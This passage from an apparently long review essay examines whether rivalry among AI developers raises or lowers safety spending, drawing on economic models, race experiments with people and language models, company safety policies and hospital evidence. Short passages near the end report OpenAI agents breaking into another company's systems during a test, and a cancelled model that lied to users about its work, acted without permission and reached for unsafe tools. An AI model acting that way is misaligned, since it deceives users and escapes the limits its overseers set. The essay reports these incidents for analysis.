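The result is different if one counts all the safety work done by the end of the takeoff period instead of the work done each month. Slower laboratories have many more months to work, and the later months provide the most computing power because it doubles every six months. By the end, each of two laboratories has used about five times as much computing power for safety as each of four, and the two together have used more than twice as much as the four together. A race can therefore leave every annual safety budget intact and still reduce the work completed before the most powerful systems arrive. In Gan's model, though, the damage comes from the lost months, not the lost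 computing power.

The fixed 5% also obscures the laboratories' incentives. Their payoff doesn't include revenue from customers, so they gain nothing from the computing power that serves customers. Gan acknowledges that a laboratory free to choose would move that computing power into safety. If the model let the laboratories set their own safety budgets and changed nothing else, they would spend more on safety than it assumes, even as rivals. Real companies need their customers' money, so this isn't a prediction, but it shows that we can learn little about safety budgets from the model.

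### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan also estimates what would happen if laboratories still ignored the harm they do to each other but arriving early no longer helped them win the prize. They would put only 0.33% of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% under racing to 12%. A common rule would lower it to 5.8%, or to 4.1% if safety also got 25% of computing power. By this measure, the contest explains 91% of the drop from 75% to 5.8%.

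The contest accounts for much less of the gap if laboratories first stop ignoring the harm. Laboratories that count the full hazard of their own research but still compete for the prize have a 33% chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the hazard needs only a third of the private gain to justify the same speed, so the prize is three times as strong an incentive. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

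Even that average depends on how dangerous full-speed development is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, readjusting *κ* so that racing laboratories again put half of their computing power into capability research:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month at the racing pace | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
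| Gap explained by the contest if it goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap explained by the contest if the ignored harm goes first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

With the lower risk, the contest's part of the hurdle shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to about 1, and the ignored harm explains more of the gap on average. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, discounting and the ignored harm are enough, without any contest, to make laboratories race at least as fast as Gan assumed. The survey medians of 5–10% are below that threshold, but Gan argues that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such unconditional estimates.

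The risk of racing also depends on how much a lead is worth. At the *κ* that Gan uses, a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. If *κ* is half as large, the three laboratories put only 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Someone who expects customers to switch easily to a latecomer's better model has reason to use a lower *κ* and expect a slower, safer race.

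## When rivalry leaves safety spending unchanged or raises it

In the models of racing, safety mainly slows a developer down. But accidents cost money, and a firm that has fewer of them can undercut its rivals. A firm may also gain by letting a rival go first, or by slowing down to avoid a disaster that would end its own profits. Some of these incentives affect how much firms spend on safety, and others affect only how fast they go.

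### Firms that pay for their own accidents

In Tsoy's model of a provider and its competing customers, the customers might be travel agencies that use the provider's language model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces the fine or bad publicity, and the provider doesn't. Each agency can make such accidents rarer by collecting safety training data.

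Safety data lowers an agency's average cost per sale, because fewer sales end in an accident. With lower costs the agency can sell more, and some of those extra sales come from its rivals. The agency counts them as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from them. Competing agencies therefore buy more safety data than they would if they were maximising their joint profit. An agency's gain from cutting its own costs exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

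(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. If *γ* is 0.8, the factor is 1.7 with two agencies and 3.7 with five.

The table shows what this means for safety data, with the amount each of two competing agencies collects set at 100. It assumes that doubling an agency's data halves its avoidable accidents per sale, and it leaves out any data from the provider.

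| Agencies | Data per agency, competing | Data per agency, maximising joint profit | Industry total, competing | Industry total, maximising joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 200 | 155 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 399 | 209 |

Going from two agencies to five lowers each one's safety data by 20%, because each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. The industry's total safety spending still doubles, and safety takes a larger share of each agency's revenue because its sales fall by 46%. Customers are less safe despite the higher spending, because each agency pays for data that protects only its own customers. Each agency has 25% more avoidable accidents per sale, and the industry has 69% more in all, partly because it sells more.

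The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it can charge more for a safer model. It bargains over the fee with each agency separately, so it gets only part of what the agencies gain. If it gets half, through a flat subscription fee, and *ρ* (the discount on its data in the earlier formula) is 0.5, it collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's joint profit. Together the agencies would be willing to pay for more data, but they can't do so by bargaining separately.

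When the provider supplies more data, the agencies also collect less of their own. As long as they still collect some, they cut back just enough to offset the provider's extra data, so their chatbots become no safer. That changes when there are many agencies, because the provider's return grows with the number of its customers. It may eventually do all the safety work itself, and from then on each new customer gives it a reason to do more.

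These results don't extend to catastrophic risks, which Tsoy sets aside. The competitors in the main model are also the provider's customers, so it is weak evidence about rivalry between the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. In a rough extension to several providers, competition between them lowers their fees and leaves safety investment unchanged.

The mechanism works only if someone in the supply chain pays for the accident. Who pays matters less. Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes the fees but not the investment. But much of the harm from AI falls on people outside that chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of intimate images made with AI without the subject's consent, and notes that companies have even less reason to act when harm is delayed or hard to trace.

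Customers can also press firms directly to make products safer by leaving those they don't trust. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews research on product liability in which firms selling close substitutes compete on safety, sometimes to excess. The research also finds that the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further firms' care falls below the efficient level. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes customer pressure on AI companies, giving the example of a chief executive who promised on a Sunday to fix some of a model's faults that day. Once one company has a fix, its rivals need one too. Customers notice an unreliable chatbot within days, but they can't easily tell whether its developer tested it for the ability to help with a biological weapon, and most would gain little personally from the test.

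### Waiting for a rival's mistakes

Choi and colleagues study two firms that must decide when to release AI systems that may be unsafe. Each can release its system now or test it first and decide later. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released, and the firm then pays for some of the damage and withdraws it. If one firm releases a safe system first, it keeps more than half the market after the other enters.

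Suppose a firm with the whole market earns 100 in each of two periods if its system is safe, and loses 90 if the system is unsafe. If two firms release together, each gets half the profit or bears half the loss. Each system has a 60% chance of being unsafe, and testing finds every unsafe system. A firm that releases before its rival keeps 90% of the market. A firm that releases alone now can expect to lose 14 in the first period (40% of 100 minus 60% of 90). If both release now, each can expect to lose 7. Their combined expected profit is highest if both test before releasing.

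Being early pays off in the second period, but only if both systems are safe, since otherwise the two never compete. The early firm then gets 90 instead of 50. How much that extra 40 is worth in advance depends on how similar the systems are:

- If their risks are independent, both are safe 16% of the time, and the head start is worth 6.4. That is less than the loss from releasing early, so both firms wait.
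- If they are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, both are safe 40% of the time, and the head start is worth 16. Each firm releases early whatever the other does. Each then expects to earn 13 over the two periods, when it could have had 20 if both had waited.
- If the correlation between their risks is 0.5, the head start is worth 11.2. A firm waits if it expects its rival to wait, and releases if it expects its rival to release. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this case to the fear of missing out.

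With less reliable tests, similarity can have the opposite effect. A firm whose system closely resembles its rival's can learn whether its own is safe by watching what happens to the other. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, but tests catch only 80% of unsafe systems and a firm that releases early keeps only 55% of the market. If both firms wait, each expects a profit of 10.3. If one releases early, it expects 8 and the other expects 18. Neither wants to go first, although one early release would raise their combined profit from 20.6 to 26.

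Similarity between systems therefore encourages firms to rush when tests are good and being first is valuable, and to wait when tests are poor and a lead is worth little. Choi and colleagues call this waiting "insufficient entry", but it is insufficient only for the firms. If a catastrophe would do far more damage than the firms pay for, society is usually better off when neither firm releases early.

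Greater danger also discourages firms from releasing early. Choi and colleagues find that neither firm does so if the chance of a system being unsafe is above about 73%, assuming that an unsafe system costs a firm as much as a safe one earns and that the two periods count equally.

These results concern how quickly firms release their systems. Choi and colleagues leave out firms' investment in safety and treat testing as free. A real firm that delays its release to run more tests probably spends more on safety too, but the model can't be used to estimate how much more. The model also assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which may be impossible in the worst disasters.

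### Two firms that share one disaster

A firm gains nothing by learning from a rival's mistake if the mistake ruins them both. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine that case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported him, and the question was whether such firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

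In this model, disaster can happen whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm. Firms that are level can avoid all risk by *pacing*, which means advancing together at the same rate as safety knowledge.

For example, suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm. Profits then grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both keep pace with safety knowledge. If the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety knowledge, what they do depends on the size of that risk.

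| Yearly risk when ahead of safety knowledge | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only | Racing adds 5 points of growth, which outweighs the risk, so either firm would break away from pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races |
| Above 10% | Pacing, but not permanent racing | A leader that slows down gives up 10 points of growth, but avoids a larger risk until its rival catches up |

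High risk sustains restraint here even if the firms care only about profit, because a firm that causes a disaster loses its future earnings. Teams in the standard racing model would also lose everything in a disaster, but they can't respond to each other's restraint.

Firms give up less by holding back when safety research is faster. If safety knowledge advanced at 90% of racing speed, the two cutoffs in the example would fall to 1% and 2%. Firms that are already far ahead of safety knowledge may keep racing even if they would have paced from a safer position, because a pause would be long and their existing systems would remain dangerous during it.

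Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new models for a fixed time before releasing them. A firm can now speed up secretly and gain a lasting lead before its rival notices and starts racing too. Suppose the firms in the example discount the future at 15% a year. If the yearly risk is 6%, they can sustain pacing when the delay between building a model and revealing it is at most about two years. At 5.5%, the limit is about one year. Above 10%, they can sustain pacing with any delay.

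This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that teams can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, because those teams make a single decision. Here, information lets a firm respond when its rival speeds up, which makes speeding up less attractive.

The model takes the rate of safety progress as given. Because firms can't spend money to raise it, the model can show that rivals might slow down, but not that they would spend more on safety. If firms could pay for faster progress, each might free ride on the other's research. The model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until release, but a developer could lose control of a system it uses only internally.

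### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who think an AI race is unavoidable describe it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this description a central tenet of the case for racing and disputes it. If the race were a prisoner's dilemma, two countries that both feared a catastrophe would still each build superintelligent AI.

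*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the structure of the game depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth −10, and losing control of the AI is worth −90 to each country. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The table shows one country's expected payoff at two levels of risk.

| What the countries do | 5% risk of losing control | 20% risk of losing control |
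|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and the other pauses | +5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses and the other builds | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk of losing control, building is better whatever the other country does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a country that expects the other to pause does better by pausing too. This is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Both countries pausing is an equilibrium, and so is both building. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk rises above *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from losing control. Here that threshold is 10%. It doesn't depend on the harm from losing the race.

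*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a race between states, arguing that the danger of racing grows with the military advantage at stake. States would race only if they expected superintelligence to give them a decisive military advantage. But an AI that powerful would also be especially dangerous to lose control of, and rival states might attack the data centres used to build it before it was finished.

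The best reply is that a stag hunt can still end in a race. Fudenberg and Koh point out that when both a race and a safe outcome are possible, one firm can't bring about the safe one just by slowing down. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A country in the table's game faces the same difficulty. At a 20% risk, pausing is the better choice only if it thinks the other country is at least 44% likely to pause, and at a 12% risk that threshold rises to 81%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

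The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If one country puts it at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will build whatever the second does. The second, knowing this, will build too, because its payoff is −18 if it builds and −26 if it holds back. Restraint therefore requires both sides to be worried enough, and each to know that the other is.

The threshold may also be higher than 10%. One commenter on the post suggests that winning could be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, for instance to a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing. The threshold would then be 50%. For someone who accepts the survey median of 5%, the game is a stag hunt only if losing control would be more than 19 times as bad as winning would be good. For someone who accepts the other median, 10%, it would have to be more than 9 times as bad. That is plausible if losing control means human extinction, but a firm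 that counts only its own profits may disagree. The race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for some participants and a stag hunt for others.

### A careful rival

A choice between building and pausing doesn't settle how much a developer that keeps building should spend on safety. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* considers two developers that each divide a fixed budget between safety and capability. A developer should move money out of safety only if

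(relative fall in its chance of building a safe AI) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if its rival wins

Suppose that moving $1 million out of safety would cut the developer's chance of building a safe AI by 1% and raise its chance of winning by 2%, both relative to their current levels. The left side is then 0.5. If a rival's victory is worth three quarters as much to the developer as its own, the right side is 0.25, and the money should stay in safety. If a rival's victory is worth nothing to the developer, the right side is 1, and the money should move.

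The value a developer places on a rival's victory depends partly on how careful the rival is. Suppose the developer has a 60% chance of building a safe AI, the rival has a 90% chance, and the developer values a safe AI built by the rival at nine tenths of one it builds itself. The developer then does better on average if the rival wins (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.6), so it should move money from capability to safety. A careful competitor can therefore raise a developer's safety spending, but only if the developer cares about how AI turns out as well as who profits from it.

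### Conditions that decide the direction

The same company can face opposite pressures in different parts of its business. Customers of the company with the two products will notice bad legal advice from its chatbot, and the company will pay for it, so competition may well increase spending on that problem. But customers won't notice a rare flaw in the base model that could cause a disaster worldwide, and the company won't pay for the damage. Competition may therefore reduce spending on that flaw, especially if the company expects the first dependable coding agent to keep most of the market. The last column of the table shows whether each condition mainly affects the amount spent on safety, safety's share of resources, or the speed of development.

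| Condition | Rivalry is more likely to support safety if | Rivalry is more likely to undermine safety if | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | The firm pays for its accidents (Tsoy), or a disaster would end its own profits (Fudenberg and Koh) | The harm falls on outsiders or is hard to trace (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Amount for ordinary accidents, speed for shared disasters |
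| Whether buyers can see safety | Buyers can compare products and switch (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*) | Failures are rare, or buyers can't detect them before they happen | Amount |
| How much being first is worth | Latecomers can still win customers, so firms can afford to test or to watch a rival (Choi and colleagues) | The first firm keeps most of the market, especially if the systems are similar and tests are good (Choi and colleagues) | Speed, and also amount if safety and speed share a budget |
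| Whether resources are fixed | New rivals bring their own money, which can raise the total even if safety's share falls | More firms divide the same pool and shift it towards speed (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Amount and share |
| Whether rivals can observe each other | Firms can respond before a rival builds a lasting lead (Fudenberg and Koh) | Firms can hide their progress, or they learn that a decisive race is close and then choose only once | Speed, and also amount in a race with a single decision |

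## What experiments and the conduct of firms show

Theoretical models reach different conclusions about rivalry because they rest on different assumptions about how developers react to it. Researchers have observed how people and language models react in a simplified race, and AI companies have given some evidence of their own reactions by rewriting their safety rules and delaying model releases. Hospitals, airlines and factories are much better documented than AI companies, though their dangers are different.

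### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between a Safe step, which moved them forward by 1, and an Unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and also paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, averaging nine rounds.

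The player who had gone further by the end won £2, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's steps that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment. They received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5.

The sums of money in the table follow from these rules for a nine-round race. The last column shows what people did from the second round on.

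| Maximum risk | Each player expects if both are always Safe | Each player expects if both are always Unsafe | A player expects from one Unsafe step against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.18 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £2.06 | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £1.99 | 56% |

People were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that they would be. People took more Unsafe steps at 10%, but the researchers added that group later, and its mix of nationalities was different (67 of 97 were South African, against 24 of 105 in the 60% group). The difference in Unsafe steps isn't statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk.

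The fourth column suggests why people ignored such a large increase in risk. Against a careful rival, a single Unsafe step wins the whole prize, and in a nine-round race it carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum is 90%. The game is therefore an extreme case of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call a decisive race, in which the smallest lead decides the winner. People might respond more to risk in a race where a small lead mattered less.

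The rival's previous move best predicted whether a player would choose Unsafe. The odds were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choice.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is only just significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han examined these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting the patterns as causal.

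The experiment has more basic limitations as evidence about budgets than its small payoffs. Every participant had exactly one rival, so the results don't show what people would have done with none or with four. Participants could go slower, but they had no budget to divide and couldn't buy a test or hire an inspector, so their choices correspond to speed more than to spending. A setback also hurt only the winner, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on others.

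The small payoffs make the results harder to apply to companies, and it isn't obvious whether companies would take more risk or less. Someone playing for £2 may take a chance that an executive wouldn't take with a whole company. But executives gamble partly with other people's money, and they have more to gain from winning. The experiment does support one step in the argument about racing, which is that people become less careful when a rival is careless.

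### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while people chose it 56% of the time. The three Gemini models chose Unsafe most often, at 73% to 83%.

All of these players faced the same payoffs, so the payoffs alone can't explain how often they took risks. The averages also hide how differently the models responded to the level of risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% at all three levels. Claude Sonnet 5 was the model most like people in one respect, because its rival's last move was the best predictor of its own next move.

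Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two GPT models:

| Players | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less careful as rivals were added. This doesn't show that the number of rivals is irrelevant, because adding players also changed the payoff in each round and the length of the instructions. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and no matching two-player races for comparison.

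The wording of the instructions made a far larger difference. In a separate set of races, Pham and colleagues varied the description of the company's executive given to the model, in six steps from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-tolerant raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

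The models may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but their choices are weak evidence about how companies run by people would behave.

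### Safety rules that depend on rivals

AI companies have written into their own rules how they may respond to a rival's carelessness. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that a model capable of causing severe harm needs before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

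The clause makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's filters prevent less harm. But if each developer's system could cause a separate disaster, copying a careless rival adds to the risk. In the earlier example, two developers each have a 0.8 chance of avoiding disaster, so the joint chance is 0.64. If one becomes careless and its chance falls to 0.5, the joint chance falls to 0.40, and if the other follows, it falls to 0.25. A company that applied the third condition honestly would therefore have little room to relax its precautions against accidents.

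Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

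The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains more fully that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it expected future pressure from rivals, so the change doesn't show that such pressure had already made the company less safe.

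The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix makes some commitments conditional on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as long as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
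| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic behaves like the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which can take precautions only while it has a lead. In the second, it behaves like one of the two airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's example, each of which wants to screen bags if the other does. The appendix doesn't cover the case that worries people most, a close race against a careless rival. For that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

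Not every loosening of a safety rule comes from competition, so counting each one as evidence of racing would overstate the effect of rivalry. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring one level of its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said the dangers this level addressed didn't depend much on the few employees able to steal a model. That reason may or may not be right, but it doesn't involve competitors.

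We cannot tell from these changes what happened to spending. Anthropic's new policy also requires detailed public risk reports, some reviewed by outside experts, and sets out plans for ambitious security research. A company could increase its safety spending in the same month that it drops its promise to pause. Anthropic's policy makes one official responsible for ensuring "sufficient resources", a requirement that almost any budget could meet.

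### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 while competing hard. During the summer, hundreds of its AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

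One of the models affected was OpenAI's Astra. In early August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" abilities in cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and later concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. It delayed the release to add safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

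Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic, its closest rival, had insisted that Anthropic's own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic didn't stop at the same time, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI was therefore willing to fall behind, at least briefly, without a matching promise from its rival.

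OpenAI's cancellation of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a stronger case. The company had planned to release it in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes giving users a false account of what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

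On 28 September, one day before its annual conference for software developers, OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model because of safety concerns. It competes with Anthropic for those developers' business. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up too easily. The new model gave up less easily but was worse at staying within its instructions.

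This is good evidence that a safety test can stop a product when rivals are close behind, but weaker evidence that rivalry is harmless. Customers dislike an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, as the firms in Tsoy's model would. It also acted after a summer of embarrassing incidents, in the same month that the heads of several rival companies called for slower development, so holding back may have looked like less of a disadvantage than usual. The delay wasn't long, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

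These cases are about timing. OpenAI hasn't said how much it spent on the extra tests and safeguards, or what it did with the chips that the paused training would have used. If it used the chips for safety research, safety spending rose, but if it used them to serve paying customers, the pause could have raised revenue and left the safety budget unchanged. Sales lost by cancelling a model don't count as safety spending.

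Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Competition didn't prevent those measures, but these cases can't show whether the companies would have done more with fewer rivals.

### Hospitals, airlines and factories

Economists can come closer to an answer in industries where competition changed in some places but not others. English hospitals are an especially useful case because the government introduced competition twice, under different rules.

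In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from public buyers and could negotiate their prices. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, compared changes at hospitals with many potential competitors nearby to changes at hospitals with few. More competition shortened waiting times but raised deaths among heart-attack patients. Buyers could see waiting times, but individual hospitals' death rates were not public for most of that decade. Hospitals appear to have shortened waits at the expense of aspects of care that buyers couldn't see.

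From 2006 patients could choose their hospital and the government paid a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals had to compete for patients on quality rather than price. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) again compared more and less competitive areas before and after the change. Heart-attack mortality fell about 0.3 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation of extra competition. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that a 10% fall in market concentration reduced the heart-attack death rate by about 3%, without raising hospitals' spending.

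That last result suggests that spending can be a poor measure of safety. Competition made patients safer while spending stayed about the same, presumably because hospitals used their money better. A company under competitive pressure could also do the opposite and spend as much as before on worse tests.

The method assumes that death rates in crowded and remote areas would have moved in parallel without the reform, which nobody can check directly. Critics of the English studies also objected that people having a heart attack don't choose their hospital. The researchers replied that they used heart attacks for this reason. Ambulances usually take these patients to a nearby hospital, so a good hospital doesn't end up with the sickest ones, and its death rate is a fairer sign of its general quality.

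American evidence fits the same pattern. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, fixes the prices it pays. Kessler and McClellan (2000), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, found that in 1991 Medicare heart-attack patients were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year in the least competitive markets than in the most competitive ones, a relative difference of 4.4%. They measured competition by how far patients lived from each hospital, so that a hospital's popularity wouldn't distort the measure.

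In the early 1990s, New Jersey replaced regulated hospital prices with price competition. Volpp and colleagues (2003), in *Market Reform in New Jersey and the Effect on Mortality from Acute Myocardial Infarction*, used New York as one of their comparisons. Mortality among uninsured heart-attack patients in New Jersey rose by 41% to 57% relative to the comparison groups, with no significant change among insured patients. But the state had also cut its subsidies for treating the uninsured, so the rise can't all be attributed to price competition.

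AI companies set their own prices, and buyers can compare price and ability far more easily than the chance of a rare disaster. In these respects AI is closer to the English hospitals of the 1990s than to those of 2006. The comparison fits everyday faults better than catastrophes, because a hospital's mistakes harm only its own patients.

Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were followed by more accidents, especially among smaller airlines. She controlled for how much each airline flew, among other differences, but profits were not randomly assigned, and poor management could cause both losses and accidents. The result also does not show that competition made flying more dangerous. Accident rates continued to fall after the United States removed most controls on fares and routes in 1978.

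Workplace studies provide better evidence that a shortage of money causes harm. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after it lost cash, and fell after it gained cash. One test used a temporary American tax cut on profits brought home from abroad, which gave some companies extra cash for reasons unrelated to workplace safety. This makes it more likely that the cash caused the fall in injuries.

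Pressure from investors can have a similar effect. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found injury rates roughly 5–15% higher at companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed or comfortably beat them. The companies that only just met forecasts had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending. This is a correlation, but general prosperity doesn't easily explain it, because companies that did worse and those that did better both had fewer injuries.

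There is also evidence on competition itself from American manufacturing. *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (McManus and Schaur, 2016) compares industries during the growth of Chinese imports, which affected some much more than others. Injuries rose in the more exposed industries, mainly at smaller plants.

If the same mechanism operates in AI, competition threatens safety budgets most when it also leaves developers short of money. A developer that is losing customers and can't borrow may cut the safety tests whose absence nobody will notice that year.

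### The comparison nobody has made

No dataset tracks AI companies' safety budgets as the number of their competitors changes. Companies don't publish comparable budgets, and even perfect accounts for one year would show only that some spend more than others. A company with many rivals may spend little because of them, or because of something else, such as a growing market, that also attracted the rivals.

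A better comparison would use a rival that enters one market and not another. Suppose the company with the two products faces a new foreign coding agent because a government lifts an import ban, while the chatbot's market stays the same. The chatbot unit then gives an idea of how the coding unit would have changed without the new rival. All the figures here are invented.

| | Coding unit, before and after | Chatbot unit, before and after | Estimated effect of the new rival |
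|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget ($ million) | 100 → 200 | 100 → 120 | +80 |
| Safety spending ($ million) | 10 → 14 | 10 → 12 | +2 |
| Safety share | 10% → 7% | 10% → 10% | −3 percentage points |
| Months between releases | 12 → 8 | 12 → 12 | −4 |

Here rivalry raises the amount spent on safety, lowers its share and speeds up releases, so a study would have to measure all three.

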